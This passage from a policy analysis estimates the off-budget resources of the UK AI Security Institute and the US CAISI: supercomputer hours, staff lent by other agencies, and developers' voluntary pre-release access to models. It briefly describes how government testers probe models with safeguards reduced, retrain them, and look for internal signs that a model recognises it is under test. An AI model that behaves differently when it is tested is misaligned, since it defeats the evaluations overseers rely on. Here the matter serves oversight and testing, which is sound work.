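| 2% | 1.0m | £0.4m | £1.2m | £1.9m |
| 5% | 2.4m | £1.0m | £3.0m | £4.8m |
| 10% | 4.8m | £2.0m | £6.0m | £9.5m |
| 20% | 9.5m | £4.0m | £12.0m | £19.1m |

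The full-cost column is the best default for comparing public spending. On that basis, the whole of Isambard-AI costs about £60 million a year, the same as AISI's budget, so each 1% of the machine would add about 1% to AISI's resources. A 10% share would be useful, but far smaller than the 23-fold addition the headline figure seems to imply.

The estimated value depends much more on the share of the machine's time than on the price used. Switching from full cost to the assumed market price raises the estimate by about 60%, whereas raising the share from 1% to 20% multiplies it by 20. Idle time has a smaller effect. If the machine ran for only 80% of the possible hours, a 10% share would still account for £6 million of its annual cost, because each hour used would cost more. At the assumed market price of £2 an hour, the value of that share would fall from £9.5 million to £7.6 million.

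A real market price would still be useful, but the cost of the chips gives a rough check on the £2 figure. In the University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer*, McIntosh-Smith valued each chip at around £25,000. Over five years of constant use, that is 57p per hour, excluding the building, power, networks and staff. A cloud company must also cover these, plus idle time and profit, so £2 is plausible, though still a guess.

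The government probably has a better estimate of the price of a GPU-hour. The *AI open access call* limits free computing to 70% of a small company's eligible costs for a feasibility study and 35% of a medium-sized company's costs for experimental development, and officials can't enforce those limits without such a price. If they published it and AISI's usage, anyone could replace the guesses in the table.

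### Scarcity and priority

Every call for access to Isambard-AI has attracted more applications than the machine could serve. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports that the Sovereign AI Unit's investment fund received over 200 applications in the first three months of its computing offer, requesting more than 67 million GPU-hours in total. That is 1.4 times what Isambard-AI could supply in a year at full capacity.

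Because the time was free, those requests are a poor guide to its value. At £2 an hour they would have cost £134 million, and it's hard to believe that 200 start-ups would have paid that. But time is scarce enough that an hour for AISI usually means an hour less for someone else.

The fund responded by doubling the computing available to its companies, each of which can receive up to 1 million GPU-hours. At full cost, that maximum is about £1.3 million per company, more than AISI would get from a 2% share. The fund lists "trust & assurance" among the areas it supports, but most of its computing goes to making AI more capable or more widely used. The roadmap includes the promises of dedicated tracks for AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit in the same sentence, and under the same-rule test, a recount that includes AISI's track must also include the Unit's.

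Priority could matter more in an emergency than in an ordinary year. UKRI and the business department reserve the right to pause other users' work for urgent national needs. If they gave AISI all of Isambard-AI for a week, AISI would have about 915,000 GPU-hours, worth £1.2 million at full cost. It might struggle to rent over 5,000 connected chips at short notice at any price. But AISI cannot order a pause itself, and in an emergency involving a closed model it might need the developer's help more than extra chips.

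### The security limit

Some of AISI's most sensitive work can't use Isambard-AI. Britain classifies government information as Official, Secret or Top Secret. The system's designers wrote that only the lowest tier, Official, applied to Isambard-AI because it is a national research resource (Alam, Woods and colleagues, *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC*, 2024). They had to support AISI's work while keeping the system open to academics, who log in through their universities.

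Isambard-AI's security tier, Official, covers most of the government's daily business, including material that isn't public, and medical researchers use the machine for sensitive patient data. It is also secure enough for experiments on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. But a test that draws on secret intelligence about a weapons programme or a foreign hacking group would have to run elsewhere. Companies might also be reluctant to put the weights of an unreleased model on a university machine with thousands of users. In both cases, the replacement cost is the price of secure computing, which extra hours on Isambard-AI don't reduce.

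### The United States and Spain

The nearest American equivalent to the AIRR is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a programme led by the National Science Foundation (NSF) that gives researchers computing and other tools for AI. Its pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026). In September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million for an operations centre led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which is now working out how to run a permanent version.

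NAIRR mainly expands what academics can do. Some of its 900 teams may well study AI safety, and their work would add to the country's safety capacity, but the computing shouldn't be counted as CAISI's because CAISI neither uses nor directs it. The $35 million for the operations centre isn't a measure of safety spending, since the centre will serve every field that uses NAIRR.

The Energy Department is a more promising place to look. Its national laboratories have some of the world's fastest supercomputers, including machines for classified work on nuclear weapons, so the laboratories could in principle run tests that Isambard-AI can't. As with AISI, counting this capacity would require knowing how many hours safety testers have used.

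The researchers who retrained models to resist jailbreaks ran all their experiments on MareNostrum 5, a public supercomputer in Barcelona. Their paper reports their usage in hours and kilowatt-hours, which is more than Britain has published for AISI. But it doesn't show that Spain reserves any of the machine for safety work, as Britain says it does with its own machines.

Free supercomputer time could change the American figures much more than the British ones. At full cost, a 10% share of Isambard-AI is worth about $8 million a year. That would add a tenth to AISI's current budget, but the same allocation would equal 80% of the $10 million that Congress set aside for CAISI.

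## Staff lent by other agencies

Lent staff are harder to count than GPU-hours because agencies rarely publish how much time their employees spend on another agency's work. When officials announce that experts from several agencies are working with a safety institute, they could mean any of four arrangements, and the cost is budgeted differently under each.

| Arrangement | Who bears the cost | In the institute's budget line? |
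|---|---|---|
| Secondment with repayment | The institute, which repays the employer | Yes |
| Secondment without repayment | The employer | No |
| Seat on a joint taskforce | The member's own agency | No |
| Fellowship from a university or foundation | The university or foundation | No |

The clearest case of off-budget capacity is a secondee whose work the institute directs but whose salary someone else pays. Members of a joint taskforce keep their own jobs and managers, so their hours count towards the government's safety capacity but not the institute's. Privately funded fellows add to an institute's capacity but not to government spending.

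### American law on unpaid loans

American agencies can't freely lend staff to one another. Federal law requires them to spend money only on the purposes for which Congress provided it, and a related rule forbids an agency to augment its appropriation, or supplement what Congress gave it from another source. If the National Security Agency (NSA) pays an analyst to do the Commerce Department's work, the NSA may break the first rule, and Commerce may break the second by accepting.

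For decades the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, did not object to such loans, reasoning that all agencies belong to one government and that the lender would have paid the salary anyway. But in the Economy Act of 1932, Congress let agencies agree in writing that the one receiving a service would repay the one supplying it. One argument for repayment was that free loans discouraged sharing, because no department could neglect its own work to do another's. GAO still allowed small free loans after the Act, such as one employee in 1934, at a cost of $200, and eight employees over two years in the 1970s, at a cost of about $220,000.

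A much larger case changed the rule. In 1983 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran out of work for staff in the regional offices of an anti-poverty programme. It lent out 78 of them, 63 within the department and 15 to other agencies, at a cost of $1.776 million, and many did work unrelated to the programme that paid them. A federal employees' union objected. In GAO's *Questions Concerning the Detailing of HHS Employees* (1985; 64 Comp. Gen. 370), the Comptroller General let those loans stand but abandoned the old rule for future ones. Lending staff without reimbursement now generally breaks the purpose law and unlawfully augments the borrower's appropriation. It can also help an agency get around limits Congress has set on its spending or staff numbers.

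The ruling has two exceptions:

- An agency may lend staff for free if the work resembles or relates to its own and helps it achieve something Congress funds it to do.
- It may also do so if the effect on its budget is negligible, as when a few people go for a short time because the borrower has no other practical way to get the help.

Congress can also allow free loans of staff by statute. GAO explained in a follow-up decision that the State Department, for example, can lend staff to other agencies without repayment for up to a year, and as many as 15 at a time for up to two years. When the department borrows staff, the 1985 ruling requires it to repay the lender unless the lender's own statute allows a free loan. Any such statute has to be explicit. In GAO's *Nonreimbursable Transfer of Administrative Law Judges* (1986), the Comptroller General rejected a plan to send 15 to 20 judges from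 the National Labor Relations Board to the Labor Department for free, because the law that allowed the transfer didn't mention who would pay.

The exception for related work probably covers many of the people CAISI would most like to borrow. An NSA analyst who studies hacking tools could help test whether a model can write them, and the NSA would learn something it needs to know. In the older decisions on which the exception rests, GAO held that the lender must get a real benefit, such as not having to do the same work itself, and that finding the results interesting wasn't enough. Lending CAISI a software engineer from the Agriculture Department to maintain its test platform would presumably not qualify.

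The other exception is too narrow to supply a permanent workforce. *Non-Reimbursable Detail Agreements*, archived guidance from the Commerce Department's General Law Division, treats lending staff without reimbursement as presumptively unlawful. The division's lawyers advised that a loan justified by its negligible cost should last no more than a year, in periods of at most 120 days. CAISI is part of Commerce, but the guidance dates from 2008 and the department may have replaced it.

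An agency that lends staff under a signed repayment agreement may still not be repaid. The Navy lent an employee to the Small Business Administration for about seven weeks in 1994 on the understanding that it would be reimbursed for salary and benefits. As of May 1999 it still hadn't sent a bill, according to GAO's *Reimbursable Interagency Details* (1999), and other agencies had also failed to bill for staff they lent. Anyone counting loans to a safety institute would need the payment records as well as the agreements.

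### The TRAINS taskforce

The best-known American arrangement for sharing AI testers probably avoids these problems, because its members go on working for their own agencies. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce in November 2024 and chairs it. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members:

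- the Department of Defense, including the NSA and the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office
- ten national laboratories and the Energy Department, which oversees them
- the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its parent, the Department of Homeland Security
- the National Institutes of Health

The Department of Energy's version of the announcement (2024) lists the laboratories as Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Sandia and Savannah River. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia work on nuclear weapons. A civilian testing centre would find it very hard to hire people with that knowledge, whatever its budget, so the borrowed expertise may be worth much more than the salaries.

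By May 2026 participants came from more than ten agencies. It's hard to tell how much growth that represents, because the founding list has four entries, or seven counting the NSA, CISA and the Pentagon's AI office separately, excluding any laboratories. The number of agencies is also a poor measure of effort, since one agency could send a single person to a monthly meeting and another could send a full team.

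In its 2024 announcement, NIST promised that each taskforce member would lend expertise, technical infrastructure and other resources. Members were to develop new tests and benchmarks together, assess national security risks jointly, and take part in red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. NIST wrote more cautiously in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, that evaluators from across government "may participate" in CAISI's tests and that they regularly give feedback through the taskforce. The companies' agreements with CAISI also allow tests in classified settings, which matters for weapons specialists who can't discuss their work anywhere else. The staff time involved could range from an afternoon giving feedback on someone else's results to months building a test of a model's knowledge of nuclear materials.

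Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024) has described its part in more detail. It chose two representatives: Jessica Baweja, an applied research psychologist, and Nathan Hodas, who leads its work on generative AI. Baweja expected members to evaluate models before release and help determine the models' risks to the public. Hodas expected to explore the strengths and weaknesses of new AI systems to inform safeguards. But PNNL published this a month after the taskforce began, so it describes only what the two planned to do.

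There seems to be no public figure for how many people serve on TRAINS, how many hours they give, or how many of CAISI's evaluations they have worked on. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and TRAINS members might have worked on nearly all of them or on very few.

### What 20 specialists would cost

If each of the ten laboratories had sent two people, as PNNL did, the laboratories alone would have supplied 20 specialists. The value of those specialists depends partly on what each one costs, but much more on how much time each one gives.

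The HHS case gives a rough lower estimate of cost. The department spent $1.776 million on 78 people for about six months, or roughly $45,000 per person per year. Prices have more than tripled since 1983, so that is around $150,000 today. Those employees administered grants, and AI or weapons specialists would usually cost more. The top salary on the main federal pay scale is just under $200,000, and adding a quarter for benefits and overheads brings it to about $250,000. Most scientists at the national laboratories work for contractors outside that pay scale, so the table also includes an assumed cost of $350,000. One day a week is 20% of full time, and one day a month is about 5%.

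| Full yearly cost per person | 20 people full time | One day a week | One day a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | $3.0m | $0.60m | $0.15m |
| $250,000 | $5.0m | $1.00m | $0.25m |
| $350,000 | $7.0m | $1.40m | $0.35m |

At $250,000 each, 20 full-time specialists would cost $5 million, half of CAISI's $10 million budget. CAISI's resources would grow by half if the lending agencies paid, but if it had to repay them under the Economy Act, it would have only $5 million left for everything else. The cost of the same 20 people would equal about 18% of the $28 million that the administration requested for fiscal 2027, and about 6% of AISI's £60 million.

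Twenty taskforce members who each give a day a month amount to one full-time person, worth about 2.5% of CAISI's budget. A taskforce whose members keep their own jobs is probably closer to the right-hand column than the left.

These figures are what the staff cost the lending agency. Replacing them could cost much more, because AI companies pay far more than the government does and few people outside government know classified weapons science. Lending also doesn't increase total public spending. An analyst who spends a year on AI tests spends a year less on the lender's other work, so the institute gains capacity only through a change in the government's priorities.

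### Loans and secondments in Britain

British officials usually call a temporary move between departments a loan and keep "secondment" for moves into or out of the civil service. The two employers agree who pays. DSIT expected £1.0 million of income from secondment recharges in 2025-26, as repayment for staff it had lent to others. That would cover 12 or 13 people at an assumed £80,000 each. The figure does not show how many people DSIT or AISI borrowed.

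The AI Security Institute (AISI) doesn't seem to have published how many of its staff are secondees. It says its policy, operations and strategy teams have experience in the Prime Minister's office and the national security community, but people who used to work there aren't on loan. The government may not have a full count either. In *Artificial Intelligence: Risk Assessment* (2024), the minister Saqib Bhatti told Parliament that AISI and DSIT's AI policy directorate had roughly 200 officials between them, ten of whom worked in a central team on AI risks. Teams in at least 15 other departments also dealt with AI risks, but DSIT held no staffing numbers for them.

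A freedom of information request could fill part of the gap. The National Archives' *Staff Secondments* covers a request from a member of the public for the employer and dates of everyone who had joined the archive on secondment since July 2024. The requester also asked whether the archive had paid them or repaid their employer. The archive released some of the information. AISI's answers to the same questions would show which staff loans its budget covers.

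AISI's ties to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, are easier to document. In 2023 GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, joined the advisory board of the taskforce that became AISI, as Computer Weekly reported. In October 2026 the government announced that AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, were working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). Neither link shows that GCHQ lent AISI any staff, though both could give it valuable knowledge.

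It is less clear whether AISI hired Adam Beaumont, its former interim director, or borrowed him from GCHQ. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* describes him as GCHQ's former chief AI officer and treats the appointment as a hire that would probably strengthen AISI's work with the intelligence agencies. But UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports that he left in August 2026 to return to a previous position at GCHQ. People on loan normally return to their old employer, but so do some people who resigned. Without the terms of his appointment, it is sensible to count him as a hire, and one salary would make almost no difference to a £60 million budget.

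### Fellows and staff from outside government

Universities, foundations, think tanks and companies also place people in government. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* lists guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with nonprofits alongside ordinary federal jobs, though NIST doesn't give numbers or explain who pays. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets universities and some nonprofits lend staff to federal agencies, and the two sides can share the cost however they agree. CAISI's budget could therefore cover all, some or none of a fellow's cost.

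A register of interests from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology records that a scholar from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit research organisation, had been seconded to the department. The secondment was listed only because the scholar was related to a government adviser who had to declare family interests. Other such placements could easily be missing from public records.

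Outside employers that lend staff may want something in return. openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* reports that the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank and consultancy, and the Ellison Institute of Technology sent senior staff to DSIT, and that the AI company Faculty also placed someone there. The Tony Blair Institute hired a senior civil servant who led the government's AI programme, then sent them straight back to the same job on secondment. Critics fear that ministers are outsourcing AI policy to organisations with a stake in it.

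openDemocracy describes placements in DSIT, which was AISI's parent department at the time, but does not show that they were in AISI. A person who leads a programme to spread the use of AI belongs on the capability side. If a recount adds privately funded safety fellows to the safety side, the same-rule test requires it to add placements like that one to the capability side.

### Staff who move the other way

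Institutes also lend people, and a fair count has to subtract them. In August 2025 AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, became the Prime Minister's AI adviser and began splitting her time between the two jobs (*Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025)). She stepped back from both at the end of September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office. If AISI kept paying her whole salary, part of its budget funded advice to the Prime Minister. However, AISI also had a senior colleague who spoke to the Prime Minister directly, which many agencies would value.

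The American case is more contentious. In October 2026 The Information reported that the Trump administration planned to move three senior officials from CAISSI, as the centre is now called, to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed the story, adds that six months earlier the commerce secretary had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the planned move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department and a desire to have the centre's leaders closer to decisions about AI. In November two former officials told the AP that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. These reports do not establish that the three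 officials have formally changed jobs.

If they do move, the terms will determine who pays. The 1985 GAO decision describes a special rule for loans to the White House, under which the lending agency is entitled to repayment only for time beyond 180 days in a fiscal year. At $250,000 a year each, three officials would cost CAISSI about $370,000 for those 180 days, or 3.7% of its budget. The rule may not apply to the offices that Kratsios and Cairncross run, which are separate from the White House Office itself. Congress has little power to reverse a loan. In an older case about staff lent to the White House, GAO advised that Congress could only restrict future funding or change the law.

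The centre's independence matters more than the salaries. Critics in the AP story on ABC News worry that the White House could politicise decisions on issues such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists argued for leaving such policy to nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. The centre is in a weak position to resist pressure. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next resigned after a few months, and by August members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its test results. It stopped before the reported plan to move staff, but possibly after Kratsios and Cairncross started helping to run the centre. This timing is consistent with the critics' fears, but it doesn't show that either man caused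 the halt.

Others reply that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The history of TRAINS gives this argument some support, since the taskforce carried out a presidential memorandum on national security. A White House that cares about testing can press other agencies to lend their experts, which a small centre inside NIST can't do. The argument about money is weaker, because Congress sets the centre's budget and the administration had asked for $28 million for it months before the plan to move staff became public.

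White House backing also may not reach every agency whose help the centre needs. The centre can borrow staff only while their employers, and the people those employers answer to, are willing to lend them. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported that the administration has left CISA, a founding member of TRAINS, out of public discussions of the White House's own new AI task force. Experts told him that without CISA, the new task force could struggle to work with the operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure.

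## Access to AI models before release

A safety institute with a supercomputer and a team of borrowed weapons specialists still needs a model to test. Once a company releases a model, anyone can pay to use it. Before then, testers need the developer's permission, and neither AISI nor its American counterpart seems to have the power to require developers to give access. Pre-deployment access is an unusual kind of off-budget capacity. It costs a government very little and both institutes' best-known work depends on it, but a company can withdraw it at any time.

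### How a test works

The developer and the institute first agree on terms. An unreleased model is a trade secret and may be dangerous, so developers worry about leaks. President Trump's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), made the government's early access to models subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and insider risk.

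The developer then supplies a version of the model, which may differ from the one released to the public. If the company keeps training the model after testing ends, the test results may understate what the released version can do. According to NIST, developers also frequently give the American centre versions with safeguards deliberately reduced or removed. If a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, it may be unable to, or it may have been trained to refuse. Testers can find out which by testing it with the refusals removed. This matters because users may get around the safeguards, and someone who stole the weights could remove them with further training. Testers also need the version with its safeguards intact to judge how well they work.

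Some tests of a model take much longer than others. A model can work through an automated set of questions in hours. Repeated attempts at a long simulated cyberattack may take days, and someone has to read the logs afterwards. A study of whether a model helps beginners with laboratory work needs volunteers and probably several weeks. The June order allows the government up to 30 days. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, a draft from May allowed up to 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14.

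Testers usually send their questions to a closed model on the developer's servers, so the company may be able to see what they ask. A question about a real weapons programme can reveal what a government knows. This is one reason for the classified tests that the American agreements allow. AISI tried another way to protect both sides' secrets, a secure enclave, with Anthropic and OpenMined.

It is less clear who pays for the computing. If the institute pays, the cost is already in its budget. If the developer runs the model for free, it makes a private contribution in kind, much as a foundation does when it pays for a fellow. NIST did not say which applies when it announced its latest agreements.

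Afterwards the testers tell the developer what they found. NIST describes the aim as "driving voluntary product improvements", so a company could presumably learn of a serious flaw and release the model anyway. The public usually learns less than the developer, because a full account of how to defeat a safeguard would help attackers and the government may classify other results. The American centre has stopped publishing its reports.

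### From ordinary queries to model weights

Access comes in several levels, and each lets testers find things that the others might miss.

| Access | What testers can do | What they can find | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | Ask questions as a customer would | Harmful help that the model gives, and ways around its safeguards | Abilities that refusals hide |
| Queries with reduced safeguards | Ask the same questions of a version that rarely refuses | What the model knows and can do | How well the public version's safeguards work |
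| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on their own examples | Abilities that questions don't bring out, and how easily retraining removes safeguards | Why the model behaves as it does |
| Internal documents and staff | Read training records and the company's own test results, and question its engineers | Whether the model saw the test questions in training, and problems the company already knows about | Anything the company hasn't noticed |
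| Weights | Run, alter and inspect the model on their own machines | Internal signs that, for example, a model recognises when it is under test | What was in the training data, and how the company monitors users |

The levels of access in the table are not strictly cumulative. An institute with the weights could examine the model's internals but might not know what data it was trained on, which the right engineer could explain in an hour. Access to weights is also the most demanding kind. The institute needs secure computers large enough to run the model, staff who can interpret its internals, and a developer willing to risk the theft of its most valuable property.

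The American centre has at least the second level of access, because companies frequently send it models with fewer safeguards. The AI Security Institute says its work with companies gives it "privileged access to their development approaches", which suggests it has some of the fourth level. But that phrase could mean anything from full training records to an occasional briefing. Neither institute seems to have said that it regularly holds the weights of unreleased closed models.

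### The agreements and their legal force

The American centre signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. It has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of named companies to five. These agreements cover tests before and after release, as well as other research. The commerce secretary has made the centre the industry's main government contact for such work.

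A spokesperson said in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) that the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships "reflect updated MOUs". A memorandum of understanding (MOU) usually records what two parties intend to do without giving either the right to sue if the other stops. A court would look at the wording, not just the label, but there is no public sign that a company would break the law by withholding a model. NIST calls the three newer arrangements "agreements", but they may well take the same form. It also says they were drafted to be flexible enough to keep up with advances in AI. Flexible terms are sensible when the technology changes every few months, but they presumably also leave companies more room to decide what they supply.

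AISI's access is also voluntary, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). AISI's website lists this access alongside its funding without giving the terms, so a reader could easily assume the access is as secure as the funding.

The American centre's count of more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 averages about two a month since the first agreements. How many of them depended on early access is unclear. NIST gives the number straight after mentioning tests both before and after release, so the total may include models that were already public, perhaps even the Chinese open-weight models that the centre could assess without anyone's permission. Some of the evaluations involved leading models that were still unreleased in May. AISI's figure of more than 30 is a count of models, and one model can go through several evaluations, so comparing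 the two numbers doesn't establish which institute does more.

### What access would cost

Computing is the part of access whose cost is easiest to estimate. AI companies charge by the token, and testers limit how many tokens an agent may use in each attempt at a task. Suppose a cybersecurity test uses five simulated networks and gives the agent ten attempts at each, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. The whole test uses up to 5 billion tokens (5 × 10 × 100 million). The table shows the cost of one such test, and of 30 in a year, at three assumed average rates. The average rate could be well below a company's list price, because agents reread the same text many times and companies often charge less for repeated text.

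| Assumed price per million tokens | One test | 30 tests | Share of AISI's £60m | Share of the US centre's $10m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $5,000 | $150,000 | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| $5 | $25,000 | $750,000 | 0.9% | 7.5% |
| $25 | $125,000 | $3,750,000 | 4.7% | 37.5% |

At the middle price, a year of tests would cost AISI less than 1% of its budget. The highest price would be a serious problem for the American centre, so whether the companies pay matters more there. Testers may also want to raise the computing limit, because it affects how capable an agent appears, and a limit ten times higher could make each test cost ten times as much.

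But the table covers only the cost of running the model, which anyone can pay to do after launch. The developer gives the institute permission to run it earlier, while the company can still fix a problem or delay the release. The AP story on ABC News contrasts AI testing with government crash tests of cars. A car safety agency can buy a car from a dealer and crash it without the manufacturer's consent. Unreleased AI models aren't for sale, so AISI would still need developers' permission even if its budget doubled.

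None of the usual ways to value a gift works well for pre-release access. Replacement cost can't be estimated without a market for such access. The cost to the developer is mostly computing and staff time, which could be trivial even for a test that prevents a disaster. Opportunity cost is the most misleading of the three measures. If a new model would earn $10 million a day and the developer held it back for 30 days of tests, the delay would cost $300 million, almost four times AISI's annual budget. By this measure, access would be worth more if the model sold better or the testers worked more slowly, regardless of what they found. The figure would also be wrong if the company had needed those 30 days for its own checks.

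The value of access also depends on how many skilled testers a government has. Thirty days include about 21 working days, so if a thorough test takes 300 person-days of skilled work (another assumption), it needs about 15 people for the whole period, or 29 if two companies deliver models at once. AISI has over 100 technical staff and could probably manage that. A centre with five suitable testers would complete only about a third of one test and would gain little from early access to more models.

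Money can still improve access indirectly. A company has more reason to share a model with testers who will find flaws its own staff missed, and an institute needs a decent budget to hire them. This may be part of why American companies have given their models to a British institute that couldn't compel them to. But the link between spending and access is too loose to put a price on access, because an institute can spend a great deal on excellent testers and still lose access for reasons unrelated to their work.

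### The American order and its unpublished framework

The executive order of June 2026 gave the US government a route to early access separate from the centre's agreements. It required the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", give the government access to such a model, and help choose "trusted partners" that will also get it early. The NSA's director decides which models qualify, using a classified process that measures their ability to carry out cyberattacks.

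In the Federal Register text of the order, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", though summaries often describe them as coming before public release. If those partners have the model for some weeks before launch, the government might have longer than 30 days with it before the public gets it. But 30 days is the maximum, so a company could offer two days and stay within the framework. The order also rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence or clearance for new models.

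The order does less for the safety institute than for the government as a whole. It doesn't name the Commerce Department's testing centre. The commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, is only one of the officials the lead agencies must consult, and BGR notes that the May draft left the secretary out. The order's threshold covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking might never qualify, although the centre could still test it under its own agreements. Access under the order therefore counts as government safety capacity, but the centre gains that access only if it takes part in the tests.

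In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch mistakes. She also points out that the order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners. She proposes that federally funded research centres assess the standards and that NIST publish the criteria. She accepts that another assessor would take time and money but considers this manageable, because the research centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. However, the extra step would have to fit into a fairly short period, and the order sets no minimum length for it.

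The administration met its deadline of 1 August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a voluntary programme of cybersecurity assessments. According to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. It still had not published the text when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September.

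TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026), citing Axios, reports that the review covers only closed models. This seems to leave out the models for which early testing matters most, because open weights cannot be withdrawn after release, whereas a company can restrict or repair a closed model that turns out to be dangerous. The exemption has some logic, since officials can download an open-weight model and test it for as long as they like, but they can do so only after release.

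The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit group, sued under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the framework. In September the government gave it 132 pages of records, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release key documents at the end of October, despite an agreement with the group the month before. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) gives a total of 60 withheld pages, including a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. It therefore remains unclear how much access, if any, companies have promised.

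"Voluntary" may also understate the pressure on companies. In June 2026, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 at first only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Stan, citing Bloomberg, adds that earlier that year the government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. Companies that have seen this might decide that giving the government early access is the easier option, even if no law requires it. That would make American access more dependable than the memoranda suggest, at least while the White House cares about it.

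### The request to put American tests first

British access proved less dependable. On 24 September 2026 Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported in Politico that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

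A senior administration official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The official said the request was made partly "because they're American companies" and was existing policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic seemed to have complied already. It had released its Mythos 5.1 model only to a group of American organisations and had not given it to AISI. It said it was working with the government to add more American and international partners as quickly as possible. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined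 to comment to Bloomberg.

The American argument has some force. If a model can find serious flaws in widely used software, each additional organisation that holds it adds to the risk of a leak, and a government will naturally want to repair its own systems first. A short delay might also do AISI little harm if the public release waited for both institutes.

The company might not wait for AISI. Suppose it plans to launch a model 40 days after the model is ready for outside testers. If both governments start at once, AISI has 40 days. If the Americans take the first 30 days, AISI has ten, which may be enough for automated tests but probably not for a careful study with human volunteers. If the company launches as soon as the Americans finish, AISI has none. A second team that starts late has less chance to catch what the first one missed. The request would also have put the country with the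 much smaller testing centre first, although the NSA and other agencies could make up some of the difference.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the decision. According to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), American developers can again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with the White House. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic didn't immediately respond to Reuters. In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Butcher (2026) called the reversal "a big win for the UK" and reported that British ministers were preparing to call for international regulation of AI. The reversal doesn't oblige any company to share a model, and the reports don't establish whether AISI then received Mythos 5.1.

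The public dispute lasted 17 days, though AISI had lost access to at least one model before it began. Over those weeks the institute became less able to do its best-known work on some of the world's most advanced models. Its budget and number of testers presumably stayed about the same throughout, so spending figures would not have shown the change.

### Recording access beside the money

Access therefore belongs in a separate account, reported alongside the money total in its own units. Computing is the only part of access that fits in the total, and only if the institute or another public body pays for it. Computing that a company supplies for free can go on a separate line for private contributions.

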